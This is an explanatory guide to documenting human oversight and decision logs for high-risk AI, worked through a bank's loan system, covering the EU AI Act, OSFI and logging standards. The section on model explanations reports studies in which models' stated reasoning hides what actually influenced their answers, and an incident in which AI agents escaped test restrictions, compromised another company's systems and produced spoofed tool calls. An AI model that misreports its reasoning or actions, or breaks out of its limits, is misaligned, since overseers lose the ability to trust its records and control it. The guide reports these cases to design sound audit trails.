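An organisation's model inventory can easily omit the people who oversee individual decisions and still satisfy OSFI. OSFI's inventory names a model's owner, developer, reviewer and approver, but the "model reviewer" validates the model and is not the employee who checks the model's recommendation to decline. The Playbook fills this gap by distinguishing the people who oversee a system from those who use it.

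Under Article 26(2), overseers need competence, training, authority and support. A job title isn't evidence of any of these, so the file should give the result of each overseer's last training exercise, the actions they may take without anyone else's approval, and the staffing that gives them enough time for oversight. Each role also needs a deputy with the same powers.

A stop procedure should include a way to restart. NIST suggests that organisations look for the root cause whenever someone bypasses or deactivates a system, and set criteria for putting it back into use. Without criteria, the pressure to restart grows as more customers wait, and whoever stopped the system has to keep defending that decision.

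Override rates should have both an upper and a lower threshold. OSFI lists "excessive overrides" as a possible reason to retire a model, since staff who keep correcting it evidently don't trust it. A rate near zero is also worth checking, because reviewers may have stopped reading the files. Both checks require the bank to keep override statistics, which the Playbook recommends, according to EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*.

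OSFI allows an institution to approve a model with known weaknesses if it has compensating safeguards or the people involved justify its use. For a high-tier system, a bank should require both, and give every exception an expiry date so that it doesn't become permanent unnoticed.

### How the file grows with the tier

OSFI expects institutions to record at least six facts about every model they identify: an ID, a name and description, the risk rating, the owner, the developer and the origin. For models with non-negligible risk, it expects eleven more: the version, deployment date, reviewer, approver, dependencies, data sources, approved uses, limitations, latest review date, monitoring status and next review date. The bank might scale the file to its own tiers as follows.

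| Internal tier | Form | Contents | Who challenges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A line in the inventory | OSFI's six basic facts and the everyday sign-off that counts as review | Auditors, for a yearly sample |
| Moderate | One page | All 17 facts, the oversight position, an overseer and deputy, one or two thresholds, and how to stop the system | The person who confirms the tier |
| High | Full file | All eight entries, with evidence | An independent expert who can refuse approval |
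| Critical | Full file with drill results | The same, plus staffing by hour and a tested fallback | An independent expert who has watched a stop drill and can block the launch |

A Canadian bank needs to record all 17 facts about a low-tier model in its inventory if the model still carries non-negligible risk.

The independent expert provides what NIST calls "effective challenge", which means critical questioning by experts with the authority and standing to change a design. The file should include the expert's questions, the team's answers and any resulting changes. If no file shows a change after a year of challenges, the experts are probably too deferential or too junior.

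Low-risk uses may not need a separate oversight log. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a template under the state's policy on responsible AI use, treats a signed document, an approval or a closed ticket as a sufficient record in many cases. The documentation must still specify what someone must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. In Oregon's example of an internal use that affects nobody's rights, the reviewer scans the output and checks the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates and amounts. For repetitive work, such as converting scanned pages to text, checking a sample may be enough.

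Oregon also wants reviewers to be able to say honestly, before they release anything, "If this is wrong, it's on me". This may make a reviewer more careful, but it proves no more to an outsider than a ticked box does. That hardly matters for a meeting summary, where a colleague will correct a wrong date, but it matters much more for a loan refusal. For uses it flags as higher-risk, Oregon requires more detail on risks, review requirements and safeguards.

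### A condensed file for the loan system

The example file below is for a model that the bank bought from a vendor. A real file would include people's names and links to the evidence.

| Entry | Loan system, model version 3.2 |
|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Recommends approving or declining consumer loans: 4,000 applications a day, about 1,000 recommended declines. Not approved for setting interest rates or assessing businesses. Handles irregular incomes badly. |
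| Tier | High; EU high-risk. A wrong refusal can do a person lasting harm, and the system handles most consumer lending. The rating assumes that reviewers catch nothing. |
| Oversight position | Declines: prior approval. Unreviewed letters wait until the next day. Approvals: live monitoring of the daily rate and a monthly sample. In timed trials a proper review took 10 minutes, so 28 reviewers working six hours each can handle 1,008 files a day. |
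| Roles | Lending reviewers can decide any file alone. The duty risk officer can suspend the system without consent; a deputy with the same power covers every absence. The head of consumer lending owns this file. Reviewers pass a practical exercise before starting and every year after that. |
| Display | Application, payslips and credit-bureau data. The recommendation and its reasons appear after the reviewer enters a provisional view. |
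| Override, escalation and stop | Overriding takes as many clicks as confirming. Doubtful files go to a senior reviewer, and the letter waits. After a stop, new applications go to staff. Restarting requires the agreement of both the head of consumer lending and the risk function. |
| Thresholds | Declines below 20% or above 30% over a week: the risk officer investigates within one working day, and the bank reassesses the tier. Overrides below 1% or above 10% over a week: a senior reviewer rereads 60 random files within five days. |
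| Approvals | The head of model risk approved version 3.2 on 1 October 2026; next review by 1 October 2027. Exception: the vendor has not supplied accuracy figures for self-employed applicants, so senior reviewers handle their declines. Expires 31 March 2027. |

Working out the details of an entry can expose a design problem that an author who wrote only "revert to manual processing" might miss. If the risk officer stops the system, staff have to decide all 4,000 applications a day. The 28 reviewers can handle 1,008, so the backlog grows by 2,992 a day, and probably by more, because a case is likely to take longer without a recommendation. The bank needs extra staff on call, simple rules for small loans or a plan for telling customers to wait.

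### Repairing a weak entry

Suppose the first draft had just one sentence on oversight: "A human reviews all decisions." This is false, because nobody individually reviews the 3,000 approvals. It is also too vague to test. The human might be an experienced lender or a temporary worker in their first week, and the review might mean reading the payslips or clicking "confirm". A reader can't tell whether it happens before the letter goes out, or whether the reviewer is allowed to disagree. A better version would be:

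> A trained lending reviewer reads the application and income evidence for every recommended decline before the refusal letter prints. The reviewer can approve the loan without a manager's consent. Nobody checks individual approvals before they take effect. The duty risk officer watches the daily approval rate, and lending staff reread a sample of approved loans each month.

An examiner could disprove this version by finding a letter sent before any review, a reviewer who lacked permission to override, or a month without a sample. In the new version, the bank also discloses that approvals get no individual check. A manager may be reluctant to put this in writing, but examiners are likely to discover it anyway, and they will trust the rest of the file more if the bank has told them first.

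### What the provider writes and what the deployer writes

The provider of a high-risk system must keep its technical documentation up to date. Annex IV of the amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires this documentation to include the oversight assessment, signed test reports, the system's expected accuracy for particular groups, and a description of relevant changes over its lifetime. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must create. The provider must keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market, but the Act gives customers no general right to see it.

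Under Article 13, the instructions for use that deployers receive must describe the system's limitations, any changes the provider has planned, and the oversight measures, including the technical features that help people interpret outputs. The deployer must follow the instructions and assign suitable overseers, but may organise its own staff as it sees fit. In the loan example, the vendor would explain that the model handles irregular incomes badly, and the bank would decide who reviews those applicants and for how long.

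Before a bank first uses AI to score consumers' credit, it must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how the bank will carry out human oversight, and the bank must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The authority may therefore read a weak description of oversight long before any inspection.

Deployers can become providers without intending to. This happens if the bank puts its own name on a vendor's high-risk system, unless a contract allocates the duties differently, or if it adapts a general-purpose chatbot to score borrowers. The original supplier must then normally share documentation and known failure modes and give technical access, but not if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A bank that ignores such a term takes on all of a provider's duties without a right to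 the supplier's help.

#### When the supplier will not disclose

Some information never reaches even the company that builds the high-risk system. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) found that when a system is built on another company's general-purpose model, the model's developer has to give the builder only high-level information, while more detailed documentation is reserved for the authorities. Article 25(4) requires the builder and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the builder needs to comply. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, but had not done so when Punzi and colleagues wrote. Until it does, firms can adapt existing sample clauses, such as those a group of public buyers drafted with the Commission's support.

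Article 25(4) does not cover a bank that buys a finished system and only deploys it, so that bank has to negotiate for itself. A vendor may have good reasons to protect its source code and training data, and the bank can usually manage without them if it can observe how the system behaves. It should ask for:

- the right to test the system on its own past applications, including many with irregular incomes
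- a written list of known failure modes, with accuracy figures for the main groups of applicants
- notice of every model change, with the right to keep the old version until the bank has tested the new one
- logs in a form the bank can link to its own case records
- a promise to give examiners directly whatever the vendor won't show the bank
- the right to suspend the system without paying a penalty

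Banks may overlook the last point. If the contract charges for a minimum number of applications a day, the risk officer has a financial reason to hesitate before stopping the system.

AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* recommends including oversight requirements in procurement documents, while the buyer can still walk away. If a vendor refuses to allow testing, NIST suggests treating the refusal as a sign of higher risk. The bank should record the refusal in the file and either limit the system's use or choose another supplier.

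### How files go wrong

AI Forum New Zealand advises organisations to define oversight separately for each system, even when two are technically similar, because their uses and effects differ. A loan file copied for the fraud blocker would require prior approval, but the fraud blocker acts too fast for that. Files can share a link to the bank's training policy, but the bank should write the purpose, oversight position and thresholds afresh for each system. An auditor can find copies by searching the files for identical paragraphs.

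Some files name an "AI oversight lead" who can only make recommendations. In its guidance on retiring systems, NIST's Playbook asks whether the person who receives a concern has authority to "modify, limit, or stop" the AI. The file should state separately who can override one decision, who can suspend the system and who can refuse a launch, because a reviewer may be able to override a decision when nobody on duty can suspend the system. It should also state whether any of these actions needs a manager's consent. An examiner can then ask when the named person last refused something and what happened next.

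A file can also become outdated. Suppose the vendor replaces version 3.2 with 3.3, which reads payslips differently, and the file still cites the trials of 3.2. NIST recommends retesting oversight practices after extensive changes to them, and a major change to the model is an equally good reason to retest. The simplest safeguard is to have the release software block version 3.3 until the file's owner has confirmed or revised each entry. The bank should also keep the old file, because someone refused a loan in March may complain in November, and the bank will have to show how oversight worked in March.

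### Does the paperwork displace safety work?

Engineers and managers often complain that they document safety instead of improving it. Punzi and colleagues, working with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, turned the Act's main technical requirements for a recruitment system into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. At half an hour per question, answering them would take one person 244 hours, or about six working weeks. The people who know the answers are often those who would otherwise be testing the system. Documents are also easier to inspect than safety, so a team under pressure may spend its time improving the file and postpone the stop drill.

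Those 488 questions cover many topics besides oversight, from training data to cybersecurity, so an oversight file should take far less time. Even 244 hours is modest for the loan system, whose reviewers spend 167 hours a day on declines. It would be far too much for a tool that tidies meeting notes, which is a good argument for Oregon's approach to low-risk uses. Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested their questions with users, so it is unclear how much the questions improve a system's safety.

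Writing things down is most useful where many people share the work. The bank's 28 reviewers on duty can't all rely on one manager's memory, and that manager may have left by the time a court asks about a refusal. Writing the file also makes a team settle questions it might otherwise avoid, such as who can stop the system at night. These benefits depend on someone using the file. At each yearly review, the bank could ask reviewers and risk officers which entries they have consulted, and delete those that nobody needs and no law or examiner requires. It could spend the time saved on timed trials and stop drills, which make the system safer and supply the evidence that the file needs.

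## What to record for each decision

EU law requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs but specifies little about what the logs must contain. An organisation therefore has to design most of the decision record itself, starting from the questions an applicant, examiner or judge may ask.

### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the logs must capture events relevant to identifying situations where the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring after the system goes on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.

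The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification:

- the start and end date and time of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data for which the search led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

Even this list leaves gaps. Suppose a system compares faces at a stadium gate with a list of banned visitors. The log must contain each face that produced a match and the names of the people who checked it. It need not contain the strength of the match, what the checkers decided, or any face that produced no match. An outsider could use the log to investigate a false alarm, but probably not a failure to recognize a banned visitor.

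The Act does not list what to record for credit scoring decisions. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reads the three purposes as concerning the system as a whole. It also finds that the Act's rules on documentation and record-keeping for high-risk systems use the word "traceability" once, without defining it, and never use "agent", "orchestration" or "reasoning". A bank that provides its own system keeps the logs as part of the records required by financial-services law, but those records were not designed for tracing what caused an AI output.

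A provider that logs only software errors and the daily decline rate could therefore arguably serve all three purposes of Article 12 and still be unable to explain an individual refusal. Applicants and courts ask about individual refusals, so the bank needs to record more than Article 12 clearly requires.

Some compliance tools make the rules look firmer than they are. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches compliance questionnaires for gaps. It treats a system ID, a timestamp, an input reference, the output, an operator ID and risk flags as mandatory log fields. These are sensible fields, but Article 12 does not list them. The software did well on 41 questionnaire items from nine systems, but the test measured agreement with two expert annotators who followed the same taxonomy as the software. It did not check whether that taxonomy states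 the law correctly.

Keeping good logs also doesn't fulfill the separate duty of human oversight under Article 14. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) says this about its own logging software.

### Where the logging standards stand

Two unfinished standards are meant to supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft written for the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation, and that the European one builds on it and maps its clauses to the Act.

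ISO/IEC 24970 reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026 and was still there in October, according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026). The European draft was open for comment from 28 May to 20 August. The catalogue entry for *prEN 18229-1*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date, about six months before the logging duty begins to apply to credit scoring.

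Like any harmonised standard, the European logging standard will create a presumption of compliance only once the Official Journal lists it. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation of the quality-management standard, EN 18286, on 19 October 2026. Until a logging standard is also listed, providers have to justify their own choice of events to log.

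CEN's draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" from the logs. The account must let an authority or the provider check that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This tests only the system, so a loan model could pass even if the bank doesn't know why a reviewer confirmed a particular decline.

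CEN also counts the absence of an expected change as an event. At the loan bank, a file that nobody has reviewed by 6 p.m. should therefore produce its own log entry. Otherwise, an auditor would see only a missing record, which could equally mean that the logging failed.

The 2025 draft of the international standard (ISO/IEC, 2025) divides a log entry into a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data itself and a severity indicator. A human override is one of its example events. The final text may differ, but a bank that builds its records from these parts now is unlikely to have to start again.

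### The fields of a decision record

A decision record should hold at least the following fields. The last column shows where the loan bank would probably find each one.

| Field | Question it answers | Usual location |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | Which entries in other systems concern this application? | All systems |
| System and version | Which model produced the output? | Scoring software |
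| Configuration | Which cut-offs, instructions, tools and permissions applied? | Scoring software |
| Input, or a reference to it | What information did the system have? | Document store |
| Data sources | Where did each item come from, and as of what date? | Document store, credit bureau's reply |
| Output and confidence | What did the system recommend, and with what scores? | Scoring software |
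| Rule or policy applied | Which version of the lending rules was in force? | Policy library |
| Display | What could the overseer see when deciding? | Review software |
| Overseer | Who reviewed the case? | Review software |
| Authority | What could that person decide alone that day? | Permissions history |
| Times | When did the overseer open and close the case, and when would the effect have become final? | Review software, print schedule |
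| Decision and reason | What did the overseer decide, and why? | Review software |
| Final effect | What actually happened to the applicant? | Letters, payments |
| Correction or appeal | Did anyone change the outcome later? | Complaints system |

These records can stay where they are, as long as all the systems share one case number and the links still work years later.

When a system uses a model at several stages, the record should give the model version for each, because an error could come from any stage. In the recruitment system that Punzi and colleagues analysed, for example, a third-party language model helps to read applications, compare them with the job description and score them. The record should also name both the model that the software requested and the one that produced the output, because a vendor can direct the same model name to a newer version.

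If the audit trail only links to an input, the link no longer shows what the system used once the data changes. A link to the applicant's payslip is fine if the bank never replaces the file, but a link to "current credit-bureau data" will return different data next month, so the bank should save the bureau's reply as it received it.

The record needs to label each confidence score with what it measures. In their proposal for an agent architecture, Sharma and Shah do not assume that a model's probability equals confidence in the whole operation, which also depends on factors such as data quality. The loan system may estimate a 34% chance of default and separately report 97% confidence that it read the payslip correctly. If the record holds only "confidence: 97%", a later reader may mistake it for a 97% chance of default.

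The bank can ask reviewers for a reason whether they confirm or override a decision, so that overriding stays as easy as confirming. A short list of common reasons makes the answers easy to count, and a text box lets reviewers describe problems that nobody foresaw.

The final effect needs its own field because a decision may not be carried out as recorded. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives each decision one record, and every component that enforces the decision adds whether it did so. At the bank, this would reveal an override that the review software accepted but the letter-printing software never received.

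Inaccurate clocks can also make the record misleading. If the review software's clock is three minutes slow, a review marked 17:58 took place at 18:01, after the refusal letter was printed. ISO/IEC asks for technical documentation that explains and justifies the accuracy of the timestamps. The bank should synchronise its clocks and log any failure to do so.

### One complete record

In this illustrative case, the loan system recommended a decline because it had mistaken a weekly wage for a monthly one. A reviewer noticed.

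| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case number | 2026-118-4471 |
| System and version | Loan system, model 3.2; document reader 1.8 |
| Configuration | Recommends a decline if the estimated chance of default exceeds 12% |
| Input | Application for €9,000 over 36 months; payslip dated 30 October 2026; credit-bureau reply |
| Data sources | Payslip uploaded by the applicant on 12 November at 13:55; bureau reply received at 14:06 |
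| Output and confidence | 14:07: decline. Estimated chance of default 34%. Stated reason: repayment of €290 is 45% of monthly income of €640. Confidence in payslip reading 97%. |
| Rule applied | Lending policy 7.1: repayments may not exceed 20% of monthly income |
| Display | Application, payslip and bureau reply from the start; recommendation and its reason from 14:38, after the reviewer entered a provisional view |
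| Overseer | Reviewer R-117, who passed the practical exercise on 14 September 2026 |
| Authority | May approve or decline any consumer loan file alone; valid on 12 November |
| Times | Opened 14:31; payslip open for four minutes; closed 14:42. Refusal letter would have printed at 18:00. |
| Decision and reason | Provisional view: approve. Final decision: approve (override). "Payslip shows €640 a week, or about €2,773 a month. Repayment is 10.5% of income." |
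| Final effect | Approval letter printed at 18:00; bank paid out the loan on 16 November |
| Correction or appeal | No appeal. On 13 November a senior reviewer opened an inquiry into other weekly-paid applicants. |

An outsider can use the payslip to check the reviewer's calculation that €640 × 52 ÷ 12 is about €2,773. They can also see that the reviewer had reached a view before the recommendation appeared, needed nobody else's consent, and had more than three hours left before the letter. Together, these entries meet Janssen's test for whether a record can show that a person was able to intervene.

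The bank can also use the record to find other applicants affected by the same mistake. It can search for declines in which document reader 1.8 processed a weekly payslip, including those that reviewers confirmed. If the record held only "override: income error", someone would have to reopen thousands of files.

The record does not show how carefully the reviewer read the payslip during those four minutes. Assessing that takes tests across many reviews.

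### When the record must show who was in control

Cars with automated driving need a record of whether the human or the machine was driving, because the driver and the manufacturer may blame each other after a crash. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on motorways. The driver may stop steering but must take over when prompted.

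The regulation therefore requires each car to have a data storage system for automated driving. This storage system records only certain events, including when the driving system was activated or deactivated, prompted the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or a controlled stop, or detected a collision or a severe failure. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to within a second and, where relevant, a reason. For example, a deactivation entry shows whether the driver pressed a button, steered or braked. The record must also identify the software version.

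An illustrative crash shows how much can depend on the order of entries:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | System asks the driver to take over because of an unplanned event |
| 14:02:12 | Driver overrides by steering |
| 14:02:12 | System detects a collision |

The last two events, the override and the collision, fall within the same second, and their order determines whether the driver or the machine was in control at impact. The regulation therefore requires entries that share a timestamp to show their order.

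A driver who was in control is not necessarily to blame. In this example, the driver had seven seconds' notice, but the system normally has to allow at least ten before it begins a controlled stop. A court might find that the driver reacted reasonably and that the car should have requested a takeover sooner. The record can't show what the driver was looking at, but it does show whether the system requested the takeover because it had classified the driver as unavailable.

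Organisations that rely on live monitoring need the same kind of entry whenever control is transferred. ISO/IEC divides a transfer into disengagement, when one controller gives up control, and engagement, when another takes it. A log should contain both. Suppose a risk officer at the bank hands over the fraud blocker at 02:10 and the night manager accepts it at 02:25. With only the first entry in the log, the handover would look orderly, even though for 15 minutes nobody was responsible for stopping the system.

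### Reconstructing a decision and reproducing it

Reconstructing a decision means establishing from records what happened, while reproducing it means running the system again and getting the same output. Being able to rerun a conventional scoring model makes detailed records almost unnecessary. If the bank has kept the model, its settings and the exact inputs, the same application should receive the same score. People often assume this is true of models in general.

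A language model may give a different answer when the same input is run again, because most services choose each word partly at random and vendors update their models. An agent may also search a website or database whose contents have changed since the first run.

Turning off the random choice of words does not guarantee that a model will give the same answer to the same prompt. In September 2025 Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large open model 1,000 times with randomness turned off. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. He traced the variation to the way servers group requests from different users. The size of the group affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. A rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the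 rest of the text may then diverge.

With modified software, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the run took about 60% longer in He's speed test. A bank that runs its own model could accept the slower speed, but one that uses a vendor's service usually can't control how the vendor groups requests.

Small differences between runs accumulate over an agent's steps. If each step has an independent 98% chance of coming out the same way, an agent that takes 30 steps will repeat its whole path only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰).

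The bank must therefore save the output when the system produces it. Rerunning a case is still useful for checking how consistent the system is. If 97 of 100 reruns of a declined application also recommend a decline, the original output was typical. If only 55 do, the result was nearly as likely to be an approval, which is a serious defect that no record of the original run would reveal. But reruns cannot prove what the system originally recommended, even if all 100 agree.

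### Why a model's explanation isn't proof

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is evidence of what the model produced, but experiments give good grounds to doubt that it describes how the model reached its answer. A log that records it as the reason for the decision may therefore be wrong.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Claude's explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so an examiner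 shouldn't assume that a more detailed explanation is more reliable.

Other Anthropic researchers compared a model's explanation with its internal computations, also in 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly. When the researchers asked how, it gave a plausible explanation, describing the method children learn at school of adding the ones and carrying the 1. But the model had used a different method, in which one set of computations estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit.

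These results come from older models and from tasks chosen to expose the problem. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models have much more trouble hiding what they are doing when a task is too hard to complete without writing out the steps. A long chain of calculations about an applicant's income may therefore be more informative than a short justification for a score, but a reviewer can't be sure from a single transcript whether the model relied on the steps it wrote.

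An agent's account of its actions can be unreliable too. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the restrictions of an internal test and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) reports that an independent review found faked tool calls, known as tool-call spoofing, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An organisation that wants to know which tools an agent used should get that information from the tools, or from software between them and the agent.

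The bank should store the model's reasoning under a label such as "explanation generated by the model", and test it before relying on it. In the weekly-wage case, the stated reason was that the repayment took up 45% of monthly income. Staff can correct the income, leave everything else unchanged and run the application again several times. If the system then recommends approval, income probably drove the decline. If it still recommends a decline, something else mattered, and the explanation was at best incomplete.

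The official commentary on the US rules for credit refusals says that a lender's stated reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually considered. A fluent but invented reason in a refusal letter could therefore break the law even if the refusal itself was justified.

### Linked records for AI agents

The agent version of the loan system takes several actions on each application and may delegate some to other agents. A chronological list does not show which action led to which, so each entry also needs a link to its parent, the step that caused it.

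The table shows how the weekly-wage case might look if agents had handled it (illustrative).

| Step | Parent | Action | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Main agent opens the application | May process this application | Two tasks to complete |
| 2 | 1 | Document agent reads the payslip | May read this applicant's documents | Monthly income: €640 (wrong) |
| 3 | 1 | Main agent queries the credit bureau | May make one lookup | No missed payments |
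| 4 | 2, 3 | Main agent drafts a refusal | May draft but not send | Letter, draft 1 |
| 5 | 4 | Reviewer R-117 rejects draft 1 | May decide any loan file | Override |

A reviewer who follows the parents back from step 5 reaches the misread payslip in step 2. The authority column shows that the main agent could not have sent the letter by itself. Sharma and Shah observe that ordinary software traces may record every call without showing which actions took place under a particular delegation. They would attach the delegation's scope, expiry date and parent to everything an agent does.

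*Agentic process evidence*, by two employees of the software company JFrog, sets out a format for such records, mainly for agents that write software. Each run of an agent produces a session log with its prompts, tool calls and replies. When the work is finished, separate software creates a signed statement that identifies the outcome, the owner and any human reviewers, and cites every session log that contributed to the outcome. In the paper's worked example, three sessions produced one change to a program. Someone who later finds a fault in the program can start from that change and retrieve all three logs.

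The format also allows a search in the opposite direction. If a tool turns out to have been compromised, the organisation can list the sessions that used it and then the outcomes those sessions affected. If the bank's document reader were faulty, for example, the bank could find the loan decision for every applicant whose payslip the tool had read.

However, the format records little about human review. An owner is mandatory, but a reviewer is optional, and the standard fields don't cover what the reviewer saw, how long they looked or why they agreed. In the worked example, the owner and the reviewer are the same person. A customer-service variant allows an organisation to leave out the session logs if they contain a third party's secrets. That may be acceptable in a case about a late parcel, but for a loan refusal it would remove the evidence an examiner needs most. The bank could use this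 format for the agents' steps and attach its own decision record for the reviewer's steps.

An approval must also be specific. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* argues that it should be tied to an action's exact details. If a reviewer approves only "send letter", the agent could change the text afterwards and still appear to have permission. Approving "send draft 1 to this applicant" means that any change needs a new approval. The paper also distinguishes the integrity of records from their completeness, and Kainan and Hershman accept that a valid signature on their statements does not prove that the statements cover every session. Comparing the agents' logs with the credit bureau's own list of lookups would reveal some omissions.

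Most of this work has not been put into practice. Kainan and Hershman describe four uses, from software development to customer support, but report no system in operation. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* outlines a good test, in which researchers would plant known violations, delete some of the records, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict or correctly say that they can't decide. Nobody had run it by October 2026. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* reports tests of working software, but they address a narrower problem, whether the record of one policy decision survives a crash. It is therefore still unknown how much linked records help an outsider reconstruct what an agent did.

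### How much to record

How much to record depends on how much harm a wrong output could do and whether anyone will need to explain an individual decision. The bank could set the following minimum for each internal tier.

| Internal tier | Every output | Selected outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Nothing beyond daily totals, the version in use, errors and stops | The human sign-off, where there is one |
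| Moderate | Case number, version, output and final effect | All fields for overrides, complaints and a random sample |
| High | All fields for decisions a person reviews; all machine fields for the rest | The human fields for automatic decisions that someone later samples or corrects |
| Critical | As for high, or a short record if volume makes that impossible | All fields for interventions, alarms, stops, transfers of control and a random sample |

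Recording everything for the loan system takes little storage. If a full record with copies of the documents takes 2 megabytes, the 1,000 declines reviewed each day need 2 gigabytes, so there is no reason to leave out fields to save storage.

The fraud blocker's decisions are harder to record in full. Suppose it checks 2 million payments a day, and a full record with the customer's recent history takes 50 kilobytes. Recording everything would take 100 gigabytes a day, which might slow down a system that has to respond in a fraction of a second. ISO/IEC acknowledges that logging adds cost and complexity and can reduce a system's performance. Full logs also contain a lot of personal data, which would be valuable to a thief, and data-protection law discourages organisations from collecting such data without need.

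The best argument for full logging is that nobody can know in advance which details will matter. ISO/IEC's draft notes that developers often learn what is important to log only once a system is running. The bank in the weekly-wage case might not have thought to record the document reader's version until it needed to find everyone affected.

Selective logging also misses errors that look normal, because it usually keeps details only when something looks unusual, such as a low confidence score or a blocked payment. For example, the loan system was 97% confident in its reading of the payslip. The stadium system's log would contain false matches but no missed ones.

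Keeping a short record of every payment and a full record of only some avoids most of these problems. At 2 kilobytes each, short records of 2 million payments take 4 gigabytes a day. Full records of, say, 10,000 blocked payments and a random 1% of the rest add about 1.5 gigabytes, for a total of 5.5 gigabytes instead of 100. If a fault wrongly lets through 200 payments, the random sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), and that full record may be enough to find the cause. The short records of the others show what happened to each payment, but perhaps not why.

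This compromise suits payments because the bank can usually refund a wrong one. It would be a poor choice for loan refusals, because every applicant may ask for the reasons and the bank could give a full answer to only about 1% of them.

The bank also has to decide what a system should do when it can't record. Under ISO/IEC's draft, the technical documentation should cover this, including cases such as the log's memory being overloaded. For the loan system, the safe choice is to hold the refusal letter until the record is saved, since a day's delay does little harm. The fraud blocker can't hold every payment in the country until recording resumes, so it could switch to the simple rules planned for a safe stop and alert the risk officer that the bank will be unable to explain some of that hour's decisions.

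## Keeping the records intact, available and lawful

The record of the weekly-wage case is of little use to an outsider if someone at the bank could have rewritten it after a complaint. The bank must also be able to find and open the record years later, and have a legal basis for keeping it that long.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. The same record always gives the same fingerprint, and even a small change to the record should give a different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new record and the previous fingerprint, so each one also depends on every earlier record.

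A toy version can be checked by hand. Suppose the bank logs whether a reviewer opened the payslip for applications 471, 472 and 473. Each record is the application number followed by 1 for "opened" or 2 for "not opened", and the three records are 4711, 4722 and 4731. Each fingerprint is the remainder after adding the previous fingerprint to the record, multiplying by 31 and dividing by 997. The first record has no previous fingerprint, so its calculation uses zero.

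| | Original record | Fingerprint | Record after tampering | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4711 | 479 | 4711 | 479 |
| Second | 4722 | 714 | **4721** | **683** |
| Third | 4731 | 302 | 4731 | **338** |

For the second record, (479 + 4722) × 31 = 161,231, and dividing by 997 leaves 714.

Now someone changes the second record to 4721 to hide that the reviewer never opened the payslip. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 683, but the log still holds 714. If the person also replaces 714 with 683, the third fingerprint no longer matches, because the auditor gets 338 and the log holds 302. To hide the change, the person has to recalculate every later fingerprint.

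The toy function has only 997 possible results, so a forger could easily find another record with the same fingerprint (5719 also gives 714). Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, far too many to search.

Checking one record in a long chain is slow, because the auditor has to recalculate every fingerprint from that record to the end. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that logs AI agents' actions in a Merkle tree instead. The software combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. To prove that a record is in the log, the auditor needs only one neighbouring fingerprint from each level. For a log of 10,000 entries, this proof took 448 bytes. The bank could use the same method to prove to an applicant that their record is in the log without revealing anyone else's.

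### What a hash chain cannot show

The chain stays valid if the review software never logs an event. It also stays valid if someone removes records from the end, as the first two toy records do without the third. Auditors can detect missing records by tracing back from the refusal letters, as described earlier.

A chain also preserves false entries. If a reviewer logs in with a colleague's password, every fingerprint will match even though the record names the wrong person.

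The most serious weakness is that someone who controls the whole chain can rebuild it. They could change 4722 to 4721, replace the last two fingerprints with 683 and 338, and leave a log that passes every internal check. Only someone who had kept the original fingerprint, 302, elsewhere would notice. Zhang accepts that a person with full control of the computer could stop the software, edit the stored data and reconstruct the tree.

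### Taking control away from any one person

The bank can therefore send its latest fingerprint to an independent timestamping service every hour. The service returns it with the date, the time and a digital signature, and never sees the records. If the bank later rewrites the chain, its fingerprints will no longer match the signed ones. Under EU law, only officially approved services can issue "qualified" timestamps. Courts presume that these timestamps are accurate and that the data they cover are unchanged.

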